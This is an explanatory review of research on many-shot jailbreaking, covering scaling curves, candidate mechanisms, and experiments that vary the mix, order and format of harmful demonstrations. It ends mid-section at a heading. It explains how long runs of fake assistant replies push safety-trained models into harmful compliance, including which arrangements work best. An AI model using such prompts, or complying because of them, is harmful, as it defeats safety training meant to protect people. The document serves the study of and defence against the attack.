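# Why many-shot prompting makes language models more willing to comply with harmful requests

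## In-context learning, refusal and the question to be answered

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it receives, called its prompt. In many-shot prompting, the prompt contains dozens to hundreds of example requests with responses, called demonstrations or shots, followed by a new request for the model to answer.

Demonstrations of a harmless task make the model better at that task. The Google DeepMind paper *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) reports significant gains across a wide variety of tasks as the number of examples rises from a few to hundreds or thousands. Demonstrations of an assistant answering requests that it should refuse have a similar visible effect, making the model more likely to answer a new harmful request. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2.0 and found that five such demonstrations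 did not work on their tasks, while 256 worked consistently. They also tested ordinary question answering in trivia, logic and common sense, and found that the effect of adding demonstrations followed a power law on both the harmless and the harmful tasks.

Many-shot prompting may increase harmful compliance (answering a request that the model's developers trained it to refuse) for the same reason that it improves performance on harmless tasks. But nobody has yet shown which parts of a model produce harmful compliance, or whether those parts also produce the improvement on harmless tasks.

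### How a model learns from its prompt, and how it learns to refuse

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it gives a high probability to each token given the tokens before it. Pretraining affects everything the model does afterwards. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

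A model with this training can pick up a task from its prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, give the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations and ends with an English word on its own. The model supplies the French without being told to translate, because that is how such a list continues. In-context learning is the general name for a change in a model's behaviour that the prompt alone causes, with no change to the weights. The change disappears once the examples are no longer in the prompt.

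Pretraining does not yield an assistant. A model fresh from it may well continue a question with five more questions, since exam papers do. Developers therefore train it further, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model practises predicting the assistant's side of conversations that show good behaviour. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same request, and shifts probability from the worse response to the better one. In reinforcement learning the model writes responses of its own, a scoring system grades them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. (The boundaries are loose. The scoring system often comes from human preferences too, so some researchers count the last two stages as one.)

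Models learn to refuse during these later stages, when the training material includes harmful requests and training favours responses that decline them. This makes declining the most probable continuation of such a request, so the model doesn't need a list of forbidden topics, and it has none. The same network produces refusals and handles other tasks, such as translating into French. Companies also put separate filters around their models, but these don't change the models themselves.

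Chat models also learn to tell speakers apart. Markers in the prompt label each stretch of text as the developer's instructions, the user's message or the assistant's reply. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that in training, the text labeled as the assistant's is usually the model's own and follows the rules, while the user's text may contain anything. Demonstrations of harmful compliance break this pattern by adding replies from what they call a "fake" assistant, and with enough examples the model responds as if it were that assistant.

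Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers), called the residual stream, for each token position. The model has layers, often dozens, and each one reads the vector and adds something to it. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. Within a layer, one kind of component works on each position separately. The other kind, the attention head, moves information between positions. It compares the current position with earlier ones, takes a weighted mixture of information from them, and adds the result to the current position's vector.

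In a standard transformer, a demonstration early in the prompt can affect the answer to a later request only through attention heads. Any effect of many-shot prompting on refusal must therefore pass through them, which narrows the search for the mechanism.

### From a few demonstrations to hundreds

In-context learning first drew wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of about 2,000 tokens, so researchers worked with few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of examples. In 2023 Rao and colleagues proposed few-shot prompts with harmful content. The same year, Wei, Wang and colleagues found in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* that demonstrations of compliance made models more likely to comply and demonstrations of refusal made them more likely to refuse. They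 offered an early theory that the examples shift weight between a safe and a harmful way of responding.

At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). By the spring of 2024, some models took a million tokens or more. Anthropic's post, published on 2 April 2024, disclosed the harmful version of many-shot prompting to the public. Anthropic had briefed other developers beforehand, and it published partly because it thought somebody else would probably find such a simple technique soon. The full study by Anil and colleagues appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Google DeepMind's paper on the harmless version is dated 17 April 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic's post.

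Anil and colleagues saw the effect in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral that are now old. Newer models still show it, though some hardly do. Dai and Patel (2026) found in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* that compliance generally rose with the share of harmful demonstrations in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. Compliance stayed low throughout in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and a good explanation should account for this exception too.

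Using many-shot prompting to elicit harmful compliance is called many-shot jailbreaking, where a jailbreak is any prompt that gets a model past its safety training. The term covers slightly more than harmful compliance as defined above. Anil and colleagues tested requests for dangerous help, yes/no questions about malign personality traits, and harmless questions that the assistant in the demonstrations answered with insults. The last two involve no harmful request to refuse, and the model departs from its training by saying "yes" to an ugly statement or by being rude. Much of the cleanest data comes from these two behaviours, which are easier to measure, and applying the results to refusal involves an assumption, though a reasonable one.

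### What an explanation has to contain

How does a prompt full of examples of compliance change what happens inside a safety-trained model, so that it answers a request it would refuse without those examples?

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that many-shot jailbreaking "can be seen as a special case of in-context learning". This is correct almost by definition, because "in-context learning" only means that the prompt changes a model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Classifying it this way doesn't explain how the prompt changes the behaviour, and Ackerman and Panickssery note that the mechanisms of in-context learning are still being actively researched. In 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues still wrote in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that the specific mechanism "remains unexplained", before proposing one of their own.

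A mechanistic explanation would have to identify which attention heads, in which layers, move information from the demonstrations to the position where the response begins. It would also have to specify what those heads write into the residual stream there. They might write a copy of how earlier responses opened, a compact summary of the task, or information about what sort of speaker is talking, and each possibility has different consequences.

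The hardest part to explain is how in-context learning affects refusal. A lone harmful request triggers some internal process that ends in a refusal, reliably enough that a handful of demonstrations often fails to disrupt it. With hundreds of demonstrations, the refusal disappears. Perhaps the process still runs as before, but a stronger push towards compliance outweighs it. Alternatively, the model may no longer detect that the request is harmful, or it may detect the harm without this triggering a refusal. The output is the same in all three cases, so only measurements inside the model can distinguish them, and those are harder to obtain than curves of compliance against number of examples.

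### The candidate mechanisms

According to the shared-circuit hypothesis, the circuits (groups of components that work together) that learn any demonstrated task also produce harmful compliance. Anil and colleagues conjectured this from the similar curves and noted that, if it is true, it may be difficult to protect a model against the harmful effect without damaging the useful one. Research on harmless tasks has already found candidate components, including induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a pattern, and task vectors, which summarize a demonstrated task.

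On the latent-inference account, the model uses the demonstrations to infer what task or speaker it is continuing. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) models this as Bayesian updating, in which each additional example shifts the model's belief towards the concept that the examples fit.

The character account is a version of latent inference in which the model infers what kind of assistant is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a long record of compliance would be evidence to the model that some other character is speaking. Anthropic, which published the post, is confident that the persona selection model captures an important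 part of how assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete.

According to the refusal-weakening account, the context weakens the model's internal signal for harm or for refusal, or the link between the two. Research on jailbreaks in general gives this account some support. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably suppressed the internal feature for harmfulness in most of the models studied. Other researchers have identified a refusal direction in the residual stream, whose strength controls whether a model refuses.

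According to the context-length account, long context degrades safety behaviour whatever it contains. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. Refusals rose from about 5% to about 40% in GPT-4.1-nano, while in Grok 4 Fast they fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or by half according to its results section. Length alone can evidently change refusal rates a lot. But it changed them in opposite directions in these two models, so it is a poor explanation for the many-shot effect, which, where it appears, has increased compliance in models from several developers.

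### What is computed, and how

These accounts mostly answer different questions, so most of them do not conflict, although some of the literature treats them as rivals. Ku and colleagues draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how these are physically realised. Ku and colleagues use bird flight as an example. Every bird has to solve the same aerodynamic problem, but different species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring, and a theory of lift is compatible with a study of wing muscles.

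In Ku and colleagues' scheme, Bayesian models belong to the computational level and induction heads to the implementation level. Latent inference is therefore mainly a claim about what the model computes, and the shared-circuit hypothesis is mainly about how it does so. Chen and colleagues' own proposal, that processing harmful demonstrations amounts to temporary fine-tuning on them, falls somewhere between. All three accounts could be true at once, and they are also compatible with refusal weakening. The heads that detect a translation task might also detect that the assistant in this conversation answers everything, and their output might lower the signal that normally triggers refusal.

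Success at one level of explanation therefore leaves most questions at another open. A Bayesian formula can predict a model's behaviour closely without showing which attention heads produce it. Bigelow and colleagues claim more than behavioural prediction, because they also apply the formula to experiments that directly alter the model's internal vectors, but even that does not identify a circuit.

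These accounts differ less than their names suggest, but they still make different predictions. If prompt length alone explained the effect, harmless text would increase compliance as much as harmful demonstrations of the same length, which the other accounts don't predict. If the model learns harmless tasks and harmful compliance through the same circuits, disabling those circuits should restore refusal, but it would not if harmful compliance had a separate mechanism. A model that has only inferred a more compliant speaker may still represent the request as harmful while it answers. The strongest form of refusal weakening rules this out because it holds that the harm signal itself fades.

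## How task performance and harmful compliance grow with the number of examples

The main evidence for the shared-circuit hypothesis is that Anil and colleagues measured similar curves for harmful and harmless tasks. The strength of this evidence depends on what they measured and how well their formula describes it. Later researchers still build on that formula or propose alternatives to it.

### The founding measurements

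Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The requests for dangerous help fell into four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. Claude 2.0 also judged whether responses were harmful. Prompted with about a dozen labelled examples, it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases.

On requests about deception, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses 1.2% of the time after 8 demonstrations, 18.4% after 32, 51.2% after 128 and 72.7% after 205. The rates after 205 were lower in the other categories, at 67.6% for discrimination, 57.4% for illegal or regulated goods and 39.1% for violent or hateful content. These historical figures don't show how a current model would respond. The paper reports no plateau in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, although the discrimination figure rose only from 64.5% to 67.6% over the last increase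 in demonstrations. The paper gives no error bars, but with a few hundred questions per category, chance could shift a rate near 50% by two or three percentage points, far too little to explain the rise.

The other two tests needed fewer demonstrations. Claude 2.0 insulted users in more than half of its responses after about 8 demonstrations, and in more than 90% after 256. On the yes/no questions about psychopathy, the researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and all five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time once the prompt held around 128 demonstrations. (They left out Google's models, which did not provide the token probabilities that the study needed.)

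A separate group within the team repeated the experiment using its own code, GPT-4 as the judge, and HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Claude 2.0 complied with none of the 200 requests when asked directly and with 31% after 128 demonstrations. On the original questions, the compliance rate at 128 demonstrations ranged from 28.9% to 64.5% across categories. The rise is therefore robust, but the rate at a given number of demonstrations depends a lot on the questions.

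### From response rates to log-probabilities

When compliance is rare, the rate of harmful responses is a poor measure of changes in a model's probability of complying. In the violent and hateful category, Claude 2.0 gave no harmful responses after either 1 or 16 demonstrations. Its probability of complying may have risen a hundredfold between the two and still been too low to produce a harmful response in the sample.

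Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a harmful response written in advance. A probability of 1% gives an NLL of 4.6, a probability of 50% gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. They averaged the NLL over many requests. In most experiments, the test responses came from the same collection as the demonstrations.

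The study adds up the NLL of every token in the response. A one-word answer can have a total close to zero, but a response of several paragraphs cannot, because the model could word its compliance in many other ways. For the dangerous requests, the plotted values lie between roughly 400 and 560. The probability of the exact text is therefore practically zero even where Claude 2.0 often complied, so only the fall in NLL is informative for long responses.

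On all three tests, the average NLL followed this formula:

NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and K is the NLL that would remain after infinitely many of them. For long responses, K should be well above zero, because even a model that imitated the demonstrated assistant perfectly could not predict its exact words.

C sets the intercept, where the curve starts. It is the curve's height above the floor at one demonstration, since n^(−α) equals 1 when n is 1. The paper describes the intercept as the likelihood of a harmful response with no demonstrations, which is nearly the same in practice, though zero cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis.

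The exponent α measures how fast the model learns from the prompt. Each doubling of n multiplies the part of the NLL above the floor K by 2^(−α), so an α of 0.5 removes about 29% of it per doubling, and an α of 1 removes half. On a log-log plot, the formula gives a straight line with a slope of −α if K is zero, and a curve that flattens towards K if K is positive.

Suppose K is zero, α is 0.5 and the response is a single word. The table uses these invented values to compare a model that starts at C = 4 with one that starts at C = 8.

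| Demonstrations | NLL, C = 4 | Probability of response | NLL, C = 8 | Probability of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2 | 14% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.5 | 61% |

Doubling C quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to reach the same NLL. The first model reaches an NLL of 0.5 after 64 demonstrations and the second after 256. In general, doubling C multiplies the required number by 2^(1/α), which would be 16 for an α of 0.25. Raising C makes the attack longer by a fixed multiple, which may be enough to prevent it if the context window is short. Lowering α towards zero would make additional demonstrations have little effect, but the safety training that Anil and colleagues examined mostly raised C.

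The table also shows why the effect can look like a threshold when only response rates are available. With C = 8, a researcher who sampled a hundred responses would probably see no harmful responses at one demonstration, one or two at 4, and many at 64, even though the NLL halves with every fourfold increase in demonstrations.

### Whether similar curves imply a shared mechanism

For the harmless side of the comparison, Anil and colleagues used six question-answering datasets: LogiQA, TruthfulQA, Winogrande, TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and CREAK. On all six, the NLL of the correct answer fell as a power law in the number of examples. Earlier research had found a similar pattern in ordinary text, where the error on each token falls as a power of the number of tokens before it.

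In the insults test, swapping the labels for user and assistant, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" moved the intercept considerably but left the slope about the same. The four categories of dangerous request also had similar exponents. If the speed of learning depends on neither the labels nor the subject, a general-purpose learning process is a natural explanation.

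The researchers renamed the user and the assistant "banana" and "orange", and compared the model's internal vectors at those words with the usual difference between its vectors for the two roles. Over the first few exchanges, the vectors for the fruit names moved towards the roles they stood for. The model apparently infers from the prompt which role each unfamiliar label stands for, though the experiment used ordinary conversations and didn't involve refusal.

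All of this fits the shared-circuit hypothesis, but it would fit fairly well even if the hypothesis were false. Power laws are common in machine learning. For example, they describe how a model's error falls with more training data, through changes to the weights rather than in-context learning. Even the simplified mathematical model in the paper's appendix produces a power law from two different sources. If harmful demonstrations gradually weakened a refusal signal while harmless ones clarified the task, both curves could still be power laws.

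Other formulas also describe the curves. Anil and colleagues propose a bounded power law, in which n is replaced by 1 + n/n₀:

NLL = C · (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K

This curve is nearly flat while n is much smaller than n₀ and approaches an ordinary power law when n is much larger. Unlike the original formula, it gives a finite value at zero demonstrations, and it fits the psychopathy results better when n is small. An additional parameter should improve the fit somewhat, as the paper acknowledges.

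Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared four formulas in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained small transformers on artificial text from five known random processes and measured how the probability of the right continuation rose with the number of examples. The power law, the bounded power law, an S-shaped logistic curve and a law derived from Bayesian updating all fitted the results with an average error of 2.7% or 2.8% of the mean value. Formulas with different rationales can therefore trace nearly the same curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them. The formulas differed more when they were fitted to the first 5% of the points and used to predict the rest, with errors of 4.9% for the Bayesian law, 6.2% for the power law, 8.1% for the logistic curve and 11.4% for the bounded power law. This favours the Bayesian law, at least for toy models.

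The range of the data also matters. On the yes/no personality questions, NLL fell by several orders of magnitude, and a straight line over that range is a real finding. On the long responses to dangerous requests, NLL fell from about 560 to 400 across the whole plot, a drop of less than 30%. Almost any smoothly falling curve looks straight on a log-log plot over so narrow a range. The format experiment has the same weakness, since the NLL of the insults stayed between roughly 120 and 140.

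The six harmless curves also came from the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, before any training as an assistant, while most of the harmful curves came from models that had gone through that training. The comparison therefore changes both the task and the training. This doesn't make the similarity spurious, and if anything it is mildly impressive that the curves have the same form despite both changes. But the shared-circuit hypothesis is about what happens inside one model, so a proper test would use harmless and harmful demonstrations in the same tuned model and fit the floor separately for each task.

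Fitting the floor separately matters because the visible steepness of a curve depends on K as well as α. At any point on a log-log plot, the steepness is α multiplied by the share of the NLL that lies above the floor. If the NLL is 500 and the floor is 400, the steepness is only a fifth of α. Visible slopes alone therefore can't show whether two tasks have the same α.

### A replication that complicates the format result

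Ackerman and Panickssery repeated the measurement on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used one set of insults and three sets of harmful requests, with up to 48 demonstrations, about as many as fitted into the 8,192 tokens that they had available. NLL again fell as a power law. This is useful confirmation, since the data from the original study mostly came from closed models and unpublished code. (They averaged NLL per token instead of adding it up, so their values are not comparable with the originals.)

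Their results on format are less favourable to the original argument. They replaced Llama's own role markers with invented ones, as an attacker would have to do if a company stripped the real markers from users' text. On the insults, the slope was −0.013 with either kind of marker, as Anil and colleagues would have predicted. But the invented markers made the slope significantly flatter on all three sets of harmful requests.

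The original format experiment used only insults, which involve no harmful request. When there is a harmful request to refuse, how fast the model learns seems to depend partly on whether it treats the earlier replies as an assistant's. That is easier to explain if the model is inferring who is speaking than if it is extracting a pattern regardless of its source. It doesn't refute the shared-circuit hypothesis, because a general learning circuit could also give less weight to examples with unfamiliar markers. It would help to know whether invented markers slow the same model's learning of harmless tasks.

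### Larger models and steeper curves

If one mechanism produces both effects, anything that speeds up learning on harmless tasks should also speed up the growth of harmful compliance. Model size may be one such factor. Anil and colleagues ran the insults test on several models from the Claude 2.0 family, all tuned with reinforcement learning but with different numbers of parameters. Larger models needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability, and their curves were steeper. They see this as an instance of larger models learning better in context on many tasks, and warn that larger models may therefore be more vulnerable.

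An appendix to the same paper points in another direction. It proposes a double scaling law, which predicts NLL from the number of demonstrations n and the number of parameters N together:

NLL = C₁ · (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + C₂ · (1 + N/N₀)^(−β)

The second term replaces the floor K and shrinks as models grow. The exponent α is the same for every model size, so in this formula a larger model starts from a better position but learns from demonstrations no faster. The formula fits TruthfulQA and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) for models of up to 52 billion parameters, but it does not fit the psychopathy questions.

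Larger models appear to learn insults faster than smaller ones, but on two harmless datasets model size makes no difference to learning speed. Taken at face value, this fits poorly with the shared-circuit hypothesis.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a lower floor makes a curve look steeper even if α is unchanged. Suppose α is 0.5 and two models each have an NLL 20 above their own floor. If the smaller model's floor is 80 and the larger model's is 30, their lines have a steepness of 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. A researcher who fitted straight lines to both would conclude that the larger model learned twice as fast. Insults are several words long and have a substantial floor, so a difference in floors could explain at least part of the size effect.

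This explanation is less convincing for the psychopathy questions, where the answer is a single word and NLL gets close to zero. The paper doesn't explain why the double scaling law fails there. The models in the appendix also belong to an older family than Claude 2.0, so comparing them directly is risky. The practical claim that larger models needed fewer demonstrations looks sound for the models tested. The claim that they learned at a higher rate is less certain and gives the shared-circuit hypothesis little support.

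### Models of 2025 and 2026

Few figures have been published for recent models. The clearest comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. Anthropic reused one of the evaluations from the 2024 study and found that Claude Opus 4 complied with requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time when the prompt contained many harmful demonstrations. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3 complied at almost exactly the same rate.

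The card does not give the number of demonstrations used for this figure, so comparing the 25% with Claude 2.0's results would be a mistake. The agreement between the three models is more informative. Their susceptibility on this test stayed the same, more than a year after Anthropic had publicly described the problem. The figure applies only to the model, and Anthropic notes that its protections against the most serious misuse include safeguards separate from the model's behaviour.

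I have not found a comparable figure for Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers harmful requests in single messages and in longer conversations, but these tests differ from many-shot tests. A long conversation may contain gradual persuasion without any demonstrations of compliance, so a good result there doesn't establish that a model resists many-shot prompts.

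The evidence on OpenAI's and Google's recent models comes from outside researchers. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that compliance rose with the number of harmful demonstrations in all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5, all of which take images as well as text. However, compliance can rise with the number of demonstrations and still be very low.

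The low compliance that Dai and Patel found in GPT-OSS-20B held across 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, with two random draws of demonstrations for each. Two different curves could explain this. The intercept may be very high and the slope ordinary, in which case each demonstration still raises the probability of compliance, but from such a low start that the rate hardly changes within the tested range. In the worked example above, making C eight times larger would multiply the required demonstrations by 64. Alternatively, the slope may be close to zero, and the model may learn nothing from demonstrations of this kind.

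Compliance rates can't distinguish between these two possibilities, but NLL could. If GPT-OSS-20B had a flat slope on harmful demonstrations and a normal one on harmless tasks, at least one model would show the effect on harmless tasks without the effect on harmful ones. A normal slope on harmful demonstrations with a high intercept would neither strengthen nor weaken the shared-circuit hypothesis.

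## What the model picks up from the examples: experiments that vary the context

The curves show how quickly harmful compliance grows with the number of demonstrations, but not what the model learns from them. The model might learn that the assistant in this conversation complies with every request, or only that it answers harmful ones. It might copy a format, such as the way each reply opens, and comply as a side effect. It might infer that the assistant is a particular kind of character. It might also learn nothing from the demonstrations, if long prompts weaken safety behaviour whatever they contain.

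Researchers can test these possibilities by changing one feature of the prompt and holding the others fixed. Such experiments can rule out some accounts of what the model's circuits extract from the demonstrations, although they can't identify the circuits themselves.

### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

Benign and harmful demonstrations both show an assistant complying, but only in the harmful ones should it have refused. Dai and Patel used this difference to test whether models learn a general rule of compliance. They put between 4 and 128 demonstrations into a prompt as earlier turns of a conversation, varied the proportion of harmful ones, and ended with a harmful request. They tested four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B.

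A version of GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refuses wrote the answers in both kinds of demonstration, so a difference in authorship can't explain the results. A separate classifier sorted the test responses into refusals and non-refusals. Every non-refusal counted as compliance, even if the answer was useless.

The study compares three hypotheses about what determines compliance. The total-count hypothesis is that the model learns that the assistant complies, so all demonstrations count equally. The harmful-count hypothesis is that only harmful demonstrations matter, because the model already answers harmless requests and learns nothing new from examples of doing so. The joint-count hypothesis is that both kinds matter but have different effects. Harmless demonstrations could then increase compliance with harmful requests, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or reduce it, which they call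 dilution.

| Hypothesis | Prediction if harmful demonstrations replace harmless ones | Prediction if harmless demonstrations join a fixed number of harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Total-count | No change | Compliance rises |
| Harmful-count | Compliance rises | No change |
| Joint-count | Depends on the two effects | Compliance rises (amplification) or falls (dilution) |

The total-count hypothesis fails because compliance changed with the mix of demonstrations even when the total stayed the same. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful demonstrations, and the differences between mixes were statistically significant at every total from 4 to 128. With 32 demonstrations, the probability of such large differences arising by chance was below 10⁻⁴⁸ in each of the three models.

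The harmless demonstrations in the main runs came from ordinary chat requests, which also differ from harmful requests in subject and length. Dai and Patel therefore repeated the test with two other sets. One contained harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and the other contained harmful requests that a model had rewritten to ask for something harmless while keeping their sentence structure. The three models showed the same trends with both sets. Neither set controls for every difference at once, but the harmfulness of the demonstrated requests is the simplest explanation for why all three sets gave the same result.

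The results for GPT-OSS-20B are less clear. The mix made a detectable difference at most prompt sizes with the ordinary chat requests, at only two of the six sizes with the sensitive questions, and at none with the rewritten requests. The lack of a detectable difference is poor evidence for the total-count hypothesis, because a model that hardly responds to demonstrations will give a nearly flat line whichever hypothesis is true.

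The failure of the total-count hypothesis also limits the refusal-weakening account. If a model responds differently to demonstrations with harmful requests than to those with harmless ones, it must still detect harm as it processes them. It could fail to detect harm in the final request, but a general failure to detect harm throughout the prompt doesn't fit these results.

### What the harmless demonstrations do

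To choose between the two remaining hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes/no outcome, to about 42,000 responses from each model:

log(odds of compliance) = β₀ + β₁ · log(N_h + 1) + β₂ · log(N_b + 1)

The odds are the probability of compliance divided by the probability of refusal. N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations, and adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of benign demonstrations when the number of harmful ones stays fixed. The harmful-count hypothesis predicts that β₂ is zero, while amplification predicts a positive value and dilution predicts a negative one.

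Coefficients on a logarithmic scale are hard to read, so the last column of the table converts them into the factor by which the odds of compliance change, according to the fitted formula, when the number of harmless demonstrations in a prompt rises from 0 to 31.

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Change in odds from 31 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
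| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

If Llama and Gemma would otherwise comply with half of the requests, 31 harmless demonstrations lower that to about 35% in Llama and about 33% in Gemma. These are large effects for examples that mostly have nothing to do with safety. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B would raise a 10% compliance rate only to about 11%. Dai and Patel suggest that its developers trained it against long runs of harmful demonstrations but perhaps not against mixtures.

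The harmful-count hypothesis is consistent with the results for OLMo but fails for the other three models, though only narrowly for GPT-OSS-20B. OLMo also showed clear amplification at an earlier stage of its training. No single rule therefore describes what all four models learn from the same demonstrations.

With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with an empty context. The harmless demonstrations must have pushed it towards refusal. If they diluted the effect of the harmful ones only by taking up some of the attention those would otherwise receive, compliance could fall back towards its level with no demonstrations, but not below it.

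Dai and Patel propose that the harmless examples reinforce a "helpful and harmless" persona. This is close to the character account, in which a long run of normal replies is evidence that the speaker is the usual assistant, which refuses harmful requests. This idea fits Llama and Gemma well. It less easily explains why the same evidence would not affect OLMo, unless OLMo's refusals depend less on who seems to be speaking.

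### The order of the demonstrations

The three hypotheses share a weakness because they refer only to the numbers of demonstrations. If those numbers determined compliance, the order of the demonstrations would make no difference. Dai and Patel also arranged 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations in five orders. In Gemma, compliance differed by 35 percentage points between the order with the harmful demonstrations last and the order with them first. The difference was about 19 points in Llama and 13 in OLMo, and there was hardly any difference in GPT-OSS-20B.

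Compliance in the three susceptible models was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last, and intermediate when the two kinds alternated or came in random order. Harmful demonstrations had nearly the same effect at the start of the prompt as in the middle. If their influence simply faded with distance, they should have had more effect in the middle, which is closer to the final request. Compliance apparently depended on whether any harmful demonstrations were near the end.

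One possible reason for this recency effect is that attention heads favour recent text, which would make the effect a limitation of how the model reads long prompts. Another is that the model tracks the current state of the conversation and infers from a run of ordinary exchanges that the assistant has gone back to behaving normally.

The main experiments on the mix of demonstrations put the harmless ones first and the harmful ones last. Adding harmless demonstrations therefore did not move the harmful ones further from the test request, so a recency effect can't explain the dilution in Llama and Gemma.

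### Copying the format without complying

A model could also comply because it copies the surface form of the demonstrated replies. If every reply opens the same way, the model may reproduce that opening and continue from it. To test this, Dai and Patel began all the demonstrated replies with the same words, using a neutral label in one version and a phrase expressing willingness to help in the other. They then recorded how often the model copied the opening in responses that complied and in responses that refused.

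With 32 demonstrations of each kind, Llama copied the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals. It copied the willing phrase in 51.5% of them, so about half of its refusals began by agreeing to help. As the share of harmful demonstrations varied, the rate at which Llama copied the neutral label stayed between 86% and 92%, while its compliance went from 10.5 points below the level with no demonstrations to 17 points above it.

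In Llama, then, learning the format and learning to comply are largely separate. A mechanism that only copied how earlier replies began would explain only how the model learns the format. The separation isn't complete, because the willing phrase also made some models comply more often and others less often.

Gemma almost never copied either opening when it refused. The willing phrase appeared in 0.1% of its refusals and in 52.1% of its compliant responses. GPT-OSS-20B generally didn't copy the format either, because it answered harmful requests with a standard refusal.

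Dai and Patel conclude that refusal acts at different points in Llama and Gemma. In Llama, refusal seems to affect what the response says, while in-context learning still determines the format. In Gemma, refusal seems to determine the whole response from the first word, so nothing learned from the demonstrations appears in it. If this is right, in-context learning can visibly affect Gemma's response only by preventing the refusal from starting.

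The evidence for Gemma is weaker than it looks. Gemma copied the neutral label in at most about 3% of all its responses, so the label's absence from its refusals doesn't mean much. The contrast is sharp for the willing phrase, but the cause could run in either direction. Gemma may copy the phrase because it is already likely to comply, or it may happen to begin with the phrase and then comply because a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. Measuring the internal signal for refusal before the first word of the response would help distinguish these explanations.

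### Demonstrations from other subjects

If a model learns to answer harmful requests in general, demonstrations about one subject should make it comply with requests about another. Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 with requests about deception. Demonstrations from all the other harmful categories worked about as well as demonstrations about deception, but demonstrations from the discrimination category alone didn't work. Most of the other categories they tested showed the same pattern.

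Latent inference would predict this. Examples of an assistant answering a hundred requests for prejudiced arguments are consistent with an assistant that will answer anything, but also with one that is just prejudiced. If the assistant also helps with violence and illegal goods, prejudice alone no longer explains its answers. The model can then infer a general willingness to help, which covers requests about deception.

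A simpler explanation, however, is that a varied set of demonstrations is more likely to include some that resemble the test request, and the model may rely mainly on those. The categories also call for different kinds of answers. In the paper's samples, the discrimination request asks for an argument and the deception request asks for instructions, so a model that had learned only to write prejudiced arguments would have little to copy when answering the deception request. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the range of subjects while keeping the closest demonstration equally similar to the test request.

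Either way, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the total-count hypothesis and also limits the harmful-count hypothesis. The discrimination demonstrations were just as numerous and all harmful, yet they did not have the same effect.

### Whether length alone is enough

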